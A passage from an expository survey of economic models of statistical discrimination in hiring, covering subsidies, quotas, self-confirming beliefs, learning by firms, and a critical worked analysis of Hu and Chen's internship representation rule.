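A worker subsidy avoids this problem because employers have no reason to lower their standard until more of group B is qualified. If the subsidy is large enough, the low equilibrium disappears, and employers come to regard group B as the better group. The government can then phase out the payments, and group B settles at group A's level. Coate and Loury therefore conclude that rewarding disadvantaged workers for getting good jobs is generally better than paying employers for promoting them.

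Their analysis also shows that an employer bound by a quota behaves as if it paid a tax on each member of group A in a good job and received a subsidy for each member of group B in one. The smaller group B is, the larger the subsidy is relative to the tax. In the patronising equilibrium of the example, the implicit subsidy is 2, just enough to make employers willing to accept failing candidates. If group B is 10% of workers, the implicit tax is only 0.22 per member of group A, too small to change how employers treat that group.

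In ordinary market analysis, a subsidy has the same effect whether the buyer or the seller receives it, because the price adjusts. Who receives it matters here because wages are fixed and, by assumption, employers and workers cannot make private deals to share the money. The advantage of the worker subsidy would probably be smaller where pay is more flexible.

Worker subsidies also fail in the extreme equilibrium where employers hire nobody from group B, because even a large bonus for getting a good job is worthless to people who expect no chance of one. An employer subsidy smaller than the loss from an unqualified hire changes nothing, and a larger one makes employers accept everyone. Coate and Loury suggest that only a quota could make progress here, and only if it led employers to choose group B's highest scorers. Employers who believe that nobody in the group is qualified have no financial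 reason to choose the highest scorers, but doing so would cost them nothing.

### Models in which workers respond differently

Patronising does damage because workers prepare less when entry is easier. Other models assume different responses. In *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination*, firms form beliefs about how well an applicant suits the job, and these beliefs improve when a group is choosier about the jobs it takes. A quota makes firms less demanding of women, who can then presumably be choosier, so their average suitability should rise. The paper therefore suggests that gender quotas could be useful, although it does not work out how the market would adjust over time.

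*Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* models an employer for whom attending to workers takes effort. In this model, a promotion quota removes the discriminatory equilibrium without creating a patronising one. The quota again acts as an implicit subsidy for promoting minority workers. Such a subsidy can therefore help or harm, depending on how workers earn promotion and how employers judge them.

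In *Affirmative Action in a Competitive Economy*, Moro and Norman (1999) let competing firms set pay according to test scores. Pay in the better job rises with the score, so members of group B who get that job under a quota still have a reason to score well. An unequal equilibrium can persist under the quota, but group B always invests more than in the most discriminatory equilibrium without one.

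However, this incentive can come at group B's expense. Fang and Moro explain that in this model, the quota pushes group B's pay in the simple job below what its members produce, while group A's members in the same job earn more than they produce. Low scorers in group B therefore lose out, which is partly why its members invest more. Moro and Norman show that a quota can encourage every member of group B to invest and still leave all of them worse off. In that case, judging the policy by the number of qualified workers or good jobs would overstate its benefit to group B.

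### Committing to one standard

A decision maker who wants to encourage investment and can commit to a rule in advance will choose the same standard for every group without a quota. Jung and colleagues reach this result in a model of crime deterrence. A court sees each person's group and a noisy signal of whether that person committed a crime. People know the court's rule when they decide whether to offend, and the groups differ in their alternatives to crime, such as legal jobs. The court wants as little crime as possible and has no preference for fairness.

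A person's incentive to obey the law depends on how much more likely a guilty person is to be convicted than an innocent one. The court does best to make this difference as large as possible for every group, by convicting whenever the signal is more common among the guilty than among the innocent. That rule does not depend on a group's alternatives to crime, so it is the same for every group. It also gives the groups equal rates of wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal, although their crime rates may still differ.

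The equivalent in hiring is to hold everyone to the standard that best rewards investing. In the example, this means accepting unclear results from both groups, which leads 64% of each group to invest. But an employer that cares about profit may not want to do this if the groups' costs differ. Suppose group B's costs are spread between 0 and 2 instead of between 0 and 1. Then 32% of the group would invest under the lenient standard and 16% under the strict one, but the employer would earn 4.8 per 100 members of group B under the lenient standard and 6.4 under the strict one. The employer would therefore choose the strict standard for group B, while a government that wanted as many qualified workers as possible would choose the lenient one.

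Jung and colleagues say that their argument applies to employment under three conditions. People have to respond to the rule, the decision-maker has to see signals from all groups equally often, and the signal has to depend only on what people did and not on their group. They expect the last two to fail in most real situations, but the result still holds in some of those cases. For example, when police search groups at different rates, the best rule for judging the people they search is still the same for everyone. But if a test is more accurate for one group than for another, the best standards may differ.

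Enforcing one standard may be easier when an algorithm makes the predictions, because a regulator can inspect them. *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu, 2023) adds this possibility to Coate and Loury's model. In the example, before any intervention, an algorithm would give someone with an unclear test result an 84% chance of being qualified if they were from group A and 59% if they were from group B. Zhu's rule replaces both figures with one weighted average, using the same weights for every test result, and lets the employer choose a single cut-off. With equal weights, both people would score 71%. Under this rule, only equilibria with one standard for both groups remain.

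Deleting group membership from the training data does not have the same effect, according to Zhu. Other details about applicants may be more common in one group, and the algorithm can use them to discriminate indirectly. Computing the shared score requires the group data because it averages over the groups explicitly.

A single standard does not guarantee a good outcome. In the example, an employer that must treat the groups alike will accept unclear results from both if group A makes up at least a quarter of workers. If group A is smaller, the employer becomes strict with everyone, and group A's investment also falls to 32%. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) finds that when assessors' initial errors about the groups are small, requiring them to examine all groups with the same intensity leaves a single stable equilibrium, but they remain slightly wrong about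 how much each group's effort achieves.

### An employer large enough to change investment

Unlike the small employers in Coate and Loury's model, a dominant employer can account for how its rule changes workers' decisions. In the example, if one employer did all the hiring, it would earn 12.8 per 100 members of group B under the strict standard and 49.6 under the lenient one. It would choose the lenient standard for its own profit, and the gap would close without any policy.

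An employer can gain from leniency without controlling the whole market. Suppose a firm has a known share m of the good jobs, workers meet it with probability m, and every other firm is strict with group B. If the firm accepts unclear results, a share 0.32 + 0.32m of group B invests. Leniency raises the firm's profit once m exceeds about 18%. At that size, the firm still loses money on workers with unclear results, but its policy leads enough additional people to pass the test to offset the loss. Small firms with the same combined share would each do better by returning to the strict standard and letting the others bear the cost.

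*Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024) studies the general case, comparing employers that anticipate workers' response with employers that only react to the current workforce. Under assumptions about wages, payoffs and the quality of the test, an anticipating employer earns at least as much and gets a more skilled workforce. The difference is clearest when unqualified hires cost the employer nothing. An employer that only reacts then accepts everyone, so nobody invests in becoming qualified and the employer earns nothing. An anticipating employer instead sets a standard that gives people a reason to become qualified.

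They also find that anticipation can nearly remove the gap between groups. If wages are high and the test separates qualified from unqualified workers almost perfectly, reactive employers can sustain a gap of almost 100 percentage points in the share of qualified workers, while an anticipating employer's gap is close to zero. The groups differ only in name, so an anticipating employer faces the same problem for each and gains by making both qualified. The assumption about the test is strong, and it rules out much of the uncertainty that gives employers a reason to use group membership.

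The benefits for workers are less reliable. Somerstep and colleagues simulated a market in which skill varies continuously and all hired workers earn the same wage. Anticipating employers got more qualified workers, but workers were worse off on average after accounting for the costs of becoming skilled. When employers competed on wages and the groups had different costs, anticipating employers no longer noticeably reduced the gap between groups. This is a harder test than Coate and Loury's case of identical groups, because part of the gap came from the difference in costs, which a change in employers' expectations could not remove.

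## Theory: wrong beliefs that hiring never tests

In Coate and Loury's model, employers are right about the present members of group B, so quotas and subsidies end the gap only if more of the group invests in skills. If employers instead underrate the group only because they never hire from it, evidence alone may be enough to end the gap. The two cases look much the same from outside, because in both, employers hire few members of group B and see no reason to hire more.

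### Self-confirming equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, every player does as well as possible given correct expectations of what the others would do, even in situations that never arise. Levine and Fudenberg dropped the requirement about situations that never arise. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, state the definition formally. A set of strategies is a self-confirming equilibrium if each player holds a belief about the others' strategies that meets two conditions:

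- The player's own strategy is a best response to the belief at every point in the game that the player expects to reach.
- The belief correctly predicts what happens when everyone follows their strategy.

A player's belief can be completely wrong about points in the game that nobody reaches. Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, but some self-confirming equilibria are not Nash equilibria. Dekel and colleagues discuss a game in which either of two players could bring in a third. One holds back because he expects the third player to go right, and the other because she expects the third player to go left. At least one of them is mistaken, but neither finds out because the third player never moves.

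Self-confirming equilibrium describes where learning can settle when people see only what others actually do. In hiring, the employer is usually uncertain about a fact about workers rather than another player's move, but the same conditions apply. The employer acts sensibly on its belief, and nothing it sees contradicts that belief. In one version of the concept, a person's belief only has to fit what they see as a result of their own choices. Two employers can then disagree about group B indefinitely, because one hires from it and the other does not.

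*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) gives two general results that bear on hiring. When feedback is less informative, a wider range of wrong beliefs can survive. Greater risk aversion also enlarges the set of self-confirming equilibria, probably because a cautious employer has more reason to stay with the group it knows.

### Right about skill, wrong about the cause

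In Coate and Loury's model, employers are in an ordinary equilibrium, and their beliefs about group B's present skills are correct. They may still blame the gap on some inherent limitation of the group. Coate and Loury think such misattribution is an important part of how stereotypes work in practice, but the equilibrium does not depend on it.

Misattribution matters more when workers invest after joining a firm, because the firm could then test its belief by trying other promotion standards. If it never does, it can be right about how its workers perform under the current standard but wrong about how they would perform under another. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium.

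A false belief about workers' present skill is hard to sustain, because test results can expose it before the employer hires anybody. In the example with three test results, 12.8% of group B passes if 32% of the group has invested, and 25.6% passes if 64% has. An employer who knows how the test works would notice the difference. The false belief can therefore last only if the employer is also unsure what the group's results mean or has no useful results to look at.

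### A firm that stops too soon

The following example has no test at all. A firm can earn 0.5 per job by using its money elsewhere. A worker from group B brings in 1 if he or she succeeds and nothing otherwise. The group's true success rate is 0.6, so the firm would gain by hiring from it. But the firm does not know the rate, and at first it regards every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). After s successes and f failures, its estimate of the rate is

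(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

This is at least 0.5 exactly when there are at least as many successes as failures. The firm therefore hires until failures first outnumber successes, then stops. Since it learns nothing more about the group after that, it never resumes hiring from it.

Let h be the chance that this happens. The first hire fails with probability 0.4, and the firm stops at once. Otherwise, with probability 0.6, successes lead by one. The record then has to slip back to level and slip once more to fall behind, and each slip has probability h. So

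h = 0.4 + 0.6h²

The solutions are 2/3 and 1. Workers succeed more often than they fail, so their successes can outnumber their failures permanently, and the probability that the firm eventually gives up is 2/3. In 40% of cases it gives up after a single hire, estimating the success rate at one third.

Suppose now that a government pays for ten trial hires and the firm must complete all ten before it can stop. If successes lead failures by k after the trial, the chance that failures ever outnumber successes is (2/3)^(k+1).

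| Successes in ten trial hires | Probability | Chance that the firm stops, then or later | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 16.6% | 100% | 16.6% |
| 5 | 20.1% | 66.7% | 13.4% |
| 6 | 25.1% | 29.6% | 7.4% |
| 7 | 21.5% | 13.2% | 2.8% |
| 8 | 12.1% | 5.9% | 0.7% |
| 9 or 10 | 4.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

The contributions add up to about 41%. Twenty trial hires would reduce the figure to 29%, fifty to 12% and a hundred to 3%. So a short trial helps a good deal but leaves a substantial risk. It helps more if the firm starts out slightly pessimistic, as if it had already seen one failure. Such a firm would never hire from group B on its own, but ten trial hires would give the group a 47% chance of lasting acceptance.

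A firm that overrates a group keeps hiring and discovers its mistake, but a firm that underrates the group can stop hiring and never find out. If the true success rate were 0.4, the firm would be certain to stop eventually, and it would be right to. A more patient firm would accept more failures for the chance to learn more. If it stopped only when failures outnumbered successes by three, it would have a 30% chance of wrongly giving up.

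However, the example does not explain a gap between groups. If the firm learned about groups A and B separately in this way, it would end up hiring from only one of them with probability 4/9, but it would exclude A as often as B. Across many firms that kept their own records, these accidents would cancel out. A gap across a whole market requires firms to share the same error or to know one group better from the start.

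The outcome also depends on whom the firm could hire instead. Suppose jobs are scarce and the firm already knows that group A succeeds 60% of the time. Group B succeeds just as often, but the firm will hire from it only while its estimated success rate is at least 60%, and chance alone will eventually push the estimate below that. The firm then stops hiring from group B for good. Trial hires would only postpone this, and the firm has no incentive to prevent it, because it loses nothing by hiring from group A. Variation among individual candidates can still get members of group B hired, because the best applicant on a given day may come from either group.

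### Many firms that learn from shared records

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, by Komiyama and Noda, analyses a market with both shared errors and varied candidates. A long series of firms each hire one worker, whose skill then becomes public. Each firm sees its candidates' characteristics, such as exam results and references, and predicts their skill from a regression on all past hires. Firms run the regression separately for each group because the same reference letter may mean different things in different groups, although characteristics and skill are in fact related in the same way in both. After a small compulsory sample from each group, each firm hires the candidate it expects to be most skilled and cares only about its own hire.

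Assuming identical groups makes the source of the gap clear, but it also makes the error look too easy to fix, since firms could avoid it by running a single regression for everybody. Firms have reason to run separate regressions when the same records mean different things for different groups. Komiyama and Noda consider such differences realistic but leave them out of their main results for simplicity.

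The damage is the total skill that firms lose by not hiring the best candidate. If each firm sees one candidate from each group, this loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of firms, so the loss per hire shrinks towards zero. Even when firms underrate the minority, the majority candidate is sometimes weak enough that the minority candidate gets the job, and that hire provides evidence that corrects the estimate. The correction is slower when candidates differ less from one another.

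The result changes when majority candidates are more numerous. With one minority candidate per vacancy, and more majority candidates than the base-2 logarithm of the number of firms, there is a substantial probability that no firm ever hires from the minority again. At least one of the many majority candidates nearly always looks better than an underrated minority candidate. The loss then grows in proportion to the number of firms. Komiyama and Noda describe the necessary imbalance as small, but it is ten to one for 1,000 firms and twenty to one for a million. Such ratios are common for some minorities in some occupations. In their simulations of 1,000 hires with two minority candidates per vacancy, lasting exclusion is rare when there are also two majority candidates, and it becomes more frequent as the number of majority candidates rises to 10, 30 and 100.

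They add that the harm would be greater if workers chose how much to invest, since being underrated would discourage them.

### Subsidies and interview quotas that can end

Each firm in this market bears the whole risk of trying a minority candidate, while all later firms share what it learns. Komiyama and Noda's first remedy is a subsidy that compensates firms for this. The government calculates the highest skill level that the data reasonably allow for each candidate and pays the firm the difference between that and the ordinary estimate. The subsidy is large for a group with few past hires and shrinks as records accumulate. It prevents lasting exclusion whatever the mix of candidates, but some payments continue indefinitely.

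Their improved version, the hybrid mechanism, ends the subsidy once the uncertainty about a candidate is small compared with the ordinary variation among candidates. From then on, minority candidates are hired often enough for learning to continue without the subsidy. Losses grow at about the same rate as before, but the total cost of the subsidy hardly rises with the number of firms. Stopping earlier saves money but leads to more hiring mistakes. The mechanism would be hard to administer because the government would need all the information that firms use to judge candidates.

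A simpler intervention is an interview quota such as the National Football League's Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. In Komiyama and Noda's version, a firm interviews two finalists and learns something about each that their records do not contain. Without the rule, both finalists are often from the majority, and the minority can again be shut out indefinitely. The rule lets a minority finalist overcome a low estimate by doing well in the interview. If the interview reveals little, this seldom happens and the rule works slowly.

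The rule also causes a loss per hire that does not shrink as firms learn. When there are many majority candidates, the rule keeps the second best of them out of the interview, even though that person is often better than the best minority candidate. In a simulation, dropping the rule after the first 100 of 1,000 hires gave smaller losses and fairer hiring. Both remedies work best when temporary, but the right time to end them depends on how much firms have learned, so a fixed end date could be too early or too late.

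### Jobs that reveal failures and jobs that reveal successes

Hiring can also leave a group untested because somebody else already has the job. In *Early-Career Discrimination*, Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2026) study an employer with one job and two workers, one from each group. Each worker has either high or low ability, and nobody knows which. The worker from group A is very slightly more likely to have high ability. The employer learns about a worker only while that worker is doing the job, and can switch workers at any time.

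In some jobs, performance shows up mainly as occasional successes, which Bardhi and colleagues call breakthroughs. Their examples are star salespeople, athletes and researchers. Suppose that a worker from group A has a 50% chance of high ability, a worker from group B has a 49% chance, and a worker of high ability has one breakthrough a year on average. The employer starts with the worker from group A and becomes more doubtful of that worker as time passes without a breakthrough. After about two weeks without one, the employer rates the two workers equally and treats them alike from then on. As the initial difference between the groups shrinks to zero, so does the difference in their expected earnings.

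In other jobs, such as flying aircraft or routine surgery, performance shows up mainly as occasional failures, or breakdowns. Here every week without a failure makes the employer more confident in the worker from group A. The worker from group B gets a chance only if the other has low ability, and only after a failure has revealed it. As the groups become almost identical, the ratio of group B's expected career earnings to group A's approaches

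(1 − p) × λ / (λ + r)

where p is the chance of high ability, λ is the rate at which workers of low ability fail, and r is the rate at which people discount the future. With p at 50%, one failure a year and a discount rate of 5%, the ratio is 0.48. Instant detection of low ability would raise it only to 0.50. If 90% of workers have high ability, the ratio is below 0.10, so the disadvantage is worst in occupations where nearly everyone is competent.

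The employer in this account correctly believes that group B is slightly less promising. But Bardhi and colleagues show that the same thing happens when the groups are identical and the employer wrongly sees a tiny difference. An error too small to matter in any single decision can determine two workers' careers. Because the error costs the employer almost nothing, Bardhi and colleagues think that hiding workers' group from the employer would equalise earnings at practically no loss.

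A pass-or-fail interview before hiring gives group B limited help. The employer resolves ties in favour of group A, so the worker from group B goes first only by passing when the worker from group A fails. Even with a nearly perfect interview, that happens at most a quarter of the time. A finely graded score makes ties rare and can raise that chance close to a half.

The gap also survives in a market with many employers and workers. Employers hire from group B only after they have tried everyone in group A and enough of them have failed, so the gap widens when there are more workers per job. Flexible pay does not remove the gap. Workers from group B could offer to work for less to prove themselves, but workers from group A would make the same offer, and employers would still choose group A. Meanwhile, workers who already have jobs build up a record and earn more. If there are more high-ability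 workers than jobs, the earnings gap never closes.

These results are strongest when one failure proves low ability. If good workers also fail sometimes, Bardhi and colleagues' proof that the gap persists requires that failures be rare or that people discount the future heavily. At a discount rate of 5% a year, failures must occur less than about once in twenty years. In simulations that follow a worker through several failures, the gap persists under a wider range of conditions. The evidence from real occupations is still indirect. Bardhi and colleagues cite a study of surgeons in which women were only slightly less able on average but received fewer referrals. To test the prediction, they propose ranking occupations by how visible failures and successes are.

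In jobs that reveal failures, a brief measure can have lasting effects. Bardhi and colleagues suggest requiring employers to hire from the disadvantaged group first, until they think equally well of both groups. If employers put the chance that a worker is skilled at 50% for group A and 49% for group B, and an unskilled worker fails once a year on average, two weeks of faultless work would be enough. If the requirement lasted longer, the disadvantage would pass to group A. Since there is only one job, the two workers' careers can still turn out unequal even when equal opinions give them the same chance of one. In jobs that reveal successes, the requirement has only a passing effect, because the gap would have closed anyway.

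### Why the diagnosis matters

Suppose employers reject group B's applicants with unclear test results, as in the three-result example, and a government pays for many trial hires from among them. If the employers' belief is self-fulfilling, 32% of the group has invested, and 59% of the trial hires will prove qualified. Employers need 67% to break even, so the trials will inform them without making them more willing to hire, and they will stop hiring these applicants when the payments end.

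Now suppose that 64% of group B has invested, perhaps because the qualification is useful in other jobs, and that employers misread the group's test results. The same programme would show employers that 84% of the trial hires are qualified, and they would keep hiring from the group without being paid to. A bonus for workers, which can end the self-fulfilling gap, would do much less here, because although more of the group might pass the test, employers would still misread the unclear results.

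*Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (2025) separates two further causes of a pay gap between equally skilled groups. Employers may start with wrong beliefs about a group's skills, or they may receive less informative signals about its members. Records of past hires could correct wrong beliefs, but improving the signals probably requires a better test.

A firm's wrong belief can also become correct over time. Suppose the firm in the trial-hire example has mistakenly stopped hiring from group B, and younger members of the group see this and prepare less. If their success rate falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the firm's low estimate is now correct. Ten trial hires would still delay its decision, but it would eventually stop hiring from the group with probability one. Even if a smaller or later trial would have been enough for the first cohort, the trial would now need to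 be large enough, and announced early enough, to give the next cohort a reason to prepare.

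## Theory: a representation rule for internships, followed by free hiring

When employers' low opinion of a group leads its younger members to prepare less, a remedy has to reach people before they decide how much to prepare. Hu and Chen try to do this with a representation rule that covers only internships and leaves firms free to hire as they please for permanent jobs. In their model, the rule closes the gap between the groups, after which firms would choose interns in the same proportions without it. However, the main theorem depends on an assumption that is easy to miss, and the claim that the rule leaves nobody worse off depends on what an internship is worth.

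### From school to permanent job

The two groups, A and B, have the same spread of ability. They differ in reputation, which is the share of a group's members who have recently performed well in skilled work. Members of a group with a better reputation pay less for any given level of investment. Hu and Chen base this on research showing that group membership affects people's access to material, social and cultural resources. Each cohort then goes through the following steps:

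1. Workers choose how much to invest. Investing more makes a worker more likely to be qualified, by the same amount in both groups.
2. Firms see each applicant's investment and group, and choose interns. Under the representation rule they set a separate standard for each group. Workers invest exactly what their group's standard requires if this costs no more than the skilled wage, and otherwise they invest nothing. Anyone who fails at this stage can never compete for a skilled job.
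3. Interns choose high or low effort. High effort makes a good result more likely, but it costs the worker something, and it costs unqualified workers more than equally able qualified ones.
4. Interns move to the permanent market and go from job to job. Firms there see each worker's record of good and bad results and decide from that alone.
5. The results of all the group's members make up its reputation, which sets investment costs for later cohorts.

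In *Bias and Diversity II*, the notes of a talk on the model, Hu (2017) compares the temporary market to internships and trainee posts. She advises firms to use affirmative action there and to "hire as you wish" for experienced workers.

The rule takes effect in step 2. Investment is easier for abler people, so the workers who meet a standard are always the ablest in their group. If firms take the same share of each group, group B's interns are therefore as able as group A's, but fewer of them are qualified because investing is harder for group B.

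### The share of good performers

A worker who makes a high effort gets a good result with probability p_H. With low effort, the probability is p_Q for a qualified worker and p_U for an unqualified one. Making an effort is worthwhile if it costs no more than the wage times the increase in the chance of a good result. Let θ_Q be the ability at which a qualified worker is just willing to make the effort, and θ_U the ability at which an unqualified worker is. F(θ) is the share of interns whose ability is below θ. If a share γ of a group's interns is qualified, the share who perform well in the next period is

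g = p_H × [1 − F(θ_Q) × γ − F(θ_U) × (1 − γ)] + p_Q × F(θ_Q) × γ + p_U × F(θ_U) × (1 − γ)

The term in square brackets is the share of interns who make a high effort, which excludes the qualified and unqualified interns who don't find it worthwhile. The second term adds the good results of qualified interns who make little effort, and the third adds those of unqualified interns who make little effort.

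Suppose that p_H is 0.9, p_Q is 0.6 and p_U is 0.3, and that 40% of qualified interns and 70% of unqualified ones do not find high effort worthwhile. A qualified intern then performs well 78% of the time and an unqualified one 48%. If 70% of group A's interns and 50% of group B's are qualified, 69% of group A's and 63% of group B's perform well.

The same equation holds in the permanent market. Firms there ask for a record so consistent that workers have as much reason to make an effort in every job as they did in the internship.

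### Why one standard for everybody can preserve the gap

This example has 100 members of each group and 40 internships, and uses the probabilities above. The shares of 40% and 70% mean that a qualified intern makes a high effort if they are among the 12 most able members of their group, and an unqualified intern does so if they are among the 6 most able. If firms hold everyone to the same investment standard, perhaps 30 members of group A and only 10 of group B meet it, because investing costs group B more. The table compares this outcome with the first cohort under the representation rule.

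| | Group A, one standard | Group B, one standard | Group A, rule | Group B, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interns | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Qualified share of interns | 60% | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Share of interns who perform well | 60% | 80% | 69% | 63% |
| Good performers per 100 members | 18.0 | 8.0 | 13.8 | 12.6 |
| Interns who make a high effort | 9.6 | 8.4 | 10.2 | 9.0 |

When both groups face the same standard, group B's interns do better than group A's, because high costs deter all but its most able members from applying. A firm that looked only at its own interns would therefore see no problem with group B. But a group's reputation depends on all its members, including those who never got in, so group B's is 10 points lower than group A's. Its next cohort again faces high costs, and few of its members can meet the standard. Hu and Chen conclude that group-blind hiring may therefore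 keep the groups unequal indefinitely. Statistical discrimination can have the same effect, though for that case they rely mainly on Coate and Loury's result.

*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) finds something similar in a model where successive generations compete by rank for scarce places. If belonging to a successful group is itself an advantage, a small lead soon becomes lasting, and in the worst case one group loses all access to the places.

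The representation rule breaks this cycle at the internship stage. In the table, it cuts the reputation gap from 10 points to about 1 in a single cohort, almost entirely because group B has more interns, although each of them is less likely to do well than the few who got in before.

### Do the groups converge?

Hu and Chen's first theorem is that under the rule the groups reach the same reputation, whatever their starting points, and stay there. As group B's costs fall, its standard rises until it equals group A's, and the rule no longer changes anybody's decision.

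The proof follows a gap once around the cycle and tries to show that it comes back smaller. It has two halves. In the first, a gap in qualification turns into a gap in performance. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

gap in g = gap in γ × [F(θ_U) × (p_H − p_U) − F(θ_Q) × (p_H − p_Q)]

The bracket is the difference between the success rates of a qualified and an unqualified intern. Here it is 0.42 − 0.12 = 0.30, so a 20-point gap in qualification becomes a 6-point gap in performance. This difference is always less than 1 in this model, so the first half of the proof is sound.

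In the second half, the gap in performance turns back into a gap in qualification through reputation and costs. The argument works only if this step does not magnify the gap. Hu and Chen state that it does not, because with proportional representation a group's reputation rises and falls in step with its interns' performance. That is true, but it does not establish how strongly reputation affects costs, or how strongly costs affect the share who are qualified. They assume only that a better reputation lowers the cost of investing.

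The size of reputation's effect matters a great deal. The table shows the qualification gap, in percentage points, if through reputation each point of the performance gap leads to one, three or four points of qualification gap in the next cohort.

| Cohort | One for one | Threefold | Fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 16.2 | 28.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 14.6 | 34.6 |
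| 5 | 0.2 | 13.1 | 41.5 |

With these numbers, the break-even point is a magnification of 3.33. Above it, the gap grows until something else stops it. If the qualified share cannot go below 30% or above 90%, the groups end up at those limits. They still have equal numbers of interns, but 75% of group A's interns perform well and only 57% of group B's. The rule then binds permanently. Just below the break-even point, the theorem still holds, but the gap closes slowly. With threefold magnification, it takes about seven cohorts to halve, which could be well over a century if reputation takes a generation to change costs.

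The groups can stay apart even if the previous cohort's performance strongly affects qualification only over a narrow range. Suppose that 80% of a group's interns are qualified if at least 65% of its previous cohort performed well, and only 30% are otherwise. The two groups can then remain permanently at 80% and 30% qualified, with 72% and 57% of their interns performing well.

Convergence seems the more likely outcome when internships are scarce and reputation works as Hu and Chen define it, as a share of all members. In the example, only a fifth of a group's members become interns, so a 6-point gap among interns is a gap of 1.2 points in reputation. Before the rule, a 10-point gap in reputation went with a 20-point gap in qualification. At that rate, 1.2 points would produce a gap of 2.4 points, and the groups would converge quickly. Convergence is less certain if young people judge their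 prospects by the members of their group whom they see in skilled jobs, since the gap among those people is larger. The model contains no data on the size of the effect in either case. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) redraws the model as a causal diagram, in which the unmeasured effect is the arrow from a group's reputation to its members' investment.

Hu and Chen's idea of reputation draws on Levin's *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation* (2009), which finds that better conditions may not help a group with a poor reputation. Asked at the 2017 talk whether a milder push towards parity would be enough, Hu said that they had not considered it explicitly. She added that other models of collective reputation usually have a range of gaps that can close without a strict rule, and a range in which a group is too far behind to recover.

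The argument has two smaller problems. First, Hu and Chen treat the cycle as one fixed function, but it depends on the wage, which falls when more workers perform well. The groups still converge because they face the same wage, but if the wage responds sharply, the level they share could swing up and down instead of settling. Second, the printed formula for reputation multiplies performance by the group's share of the population. A minority would then have a worse reputation than a majority that performed equally well, and the groups would not converge. The verbal definition and the proof leave that factor out, so it is presumably a slip.

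An earlier version of the work, *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017), avoided this difficulty by giving both groups the same share of qualified interns. Interns from both groups therefore performed equally well from the start, and only reputation had to catch up. Equal shares are hard to reconcile with the rest of the model, in which group B faces higher costs and a lower standard. The 2018 version lets the shares differ, which is more realistic but requires a proof of convergence.

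Later writers have tended to take the theorem as settled. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), for example, describes the rule as a way to "provably achieve an equitable long-term equilibrium". Models with other assumptions about feedback give mixed results. In *Dynamic fairness* (2019), a fixed fraction of any past advantage fades in each period, and equal selection rates add the same new advantage to both groups. Under parity, the only equilibrium is therefore a gap of zero, and it is stable. This is unsurprising, because nothing in the model magnifies a gap. *From Fair Decision Making to Social Equality* (2018) finds that a parity rule can restore equality, but that it can also prevent equality that would have arisen without it, or leave the groups equal but less qualified. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-Term Qualification?* finds that fixed fairness rules can either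 promote equality or increase disparity, depending partly on what drives changes in people's qualifications.

### Can firms go back to free hiring of interns?

Hu and Chen describe the equal outcome as self-sustaining and expect the rule to fall into disuse. But their proof of convergence assumes that the rule is in force, and they argue that without it a gap is not guaranteed to shrink. If so, a small new gap that opens after the rule has gone is not guaranteed to shrink either.

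Suppose the groups in the example have become equal, with 20 interns each, 60% of them qualified, and firms have returned to one standard. A small shock then raises group B's costs, so that it gets 19 places and group A gets 21. Group A now has about one more good performer per 100 members than group B. The groups drift back together if a one-point gap in reputation leads to a gap of less than about two places in the next cohort, and drift apart if it leads to a larger gap. Before the rule, a reputation gap of 10 points went with a gap of 20 places, which is almost exactly on the border, so equality might or might not survive the end of the rule.

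There are also legal and ethical reasons to ask when the rule should end. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) argues that positive action should be temporary and should tackle the cause of an inequality. It cites the United Nations convention on discrimination against women, which requires such measures to stop once they have achieved equality of opportunity and treatment. On this view, a policy has not succeeded if only continuous quotas keep the numbers equal.

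A regulator cannot tell from the number of interns whether the rule can end, because the rule fixes that number. The regulator would need to compare the standards firms apply to each group. If firms still accept less preparation from group B than from group A, the rule is still binding and it is too early to end it. Outsiders can rarely observe these standards, so it would be easier to check results in the permanent market, where firms hire freely.

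### Why easier entry need not weaken effort

A quota on the good job can give people less reason to prepare, as in Coate and Loury's patronising equilibrium. An internship quota has a weaker effect of this kind, because an internship is mainly a chance to earn the good job. Even if the rule made every member of group B an intern, being qualified would still double a member's chance of making the high effort that permanent employers look for, from 6% to 12%. With a quota at both stages, being qualified could make no difference.

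This protection depends on the second stage. If the internship itself carries most of the pay and prestige, workers get most of the reward on entry. Permanent employers also need to be able to tell good workers from lucky ones. Hu and Chen have them demand a share of good results below p_H, with an allowance for bad luck that shrinks as records grow longer. For this to work, the allowance must be at least about 17 percentage points after 20 results and 3 points after 1,000. With p_H at 0.9, a firm could ask for no more than about 73% good results from a worker with 20 on record. A qualified worker who never makes a high effort has about a one-in-eight chance of meeting that standard. In occupations where people rarely change jobs, or where results are hard to attribute, records may never become long enough.

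Short records also give permanent employers a reason to look at group membership again. Hu and Chen rule this out by assuming that these firms judge the record alone. But suppose a firm sees only one good result, from the internship. In the first cohort under the rule, the chance that this result came from high effort is 67% for an intern from group A and 64% for one from group B. A firm with plenty of jobs would ignore the difference, but one with few jobs might always choose group A. Bardhi and colleagues' work on early careers suggests that such a small preference can do considerable damage. Letting firms hire as they wish after the internship is therefore safest where records are long or permanent hiring is group-blind.

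The rule still reduces some people's investment. Workers in the model invest only as much as their group's standard for interns requires, ignoring what being qualified will be worth later. The 10 members of group B who would have met the common standard now face a lower one, so they invest less, and the share of them who are qualified falls from 60% to 50%. If workers also considered the permanent job, some would probably invest more than the minimum. The loss in investment shrinks as group B's costs fall and its standard rises.

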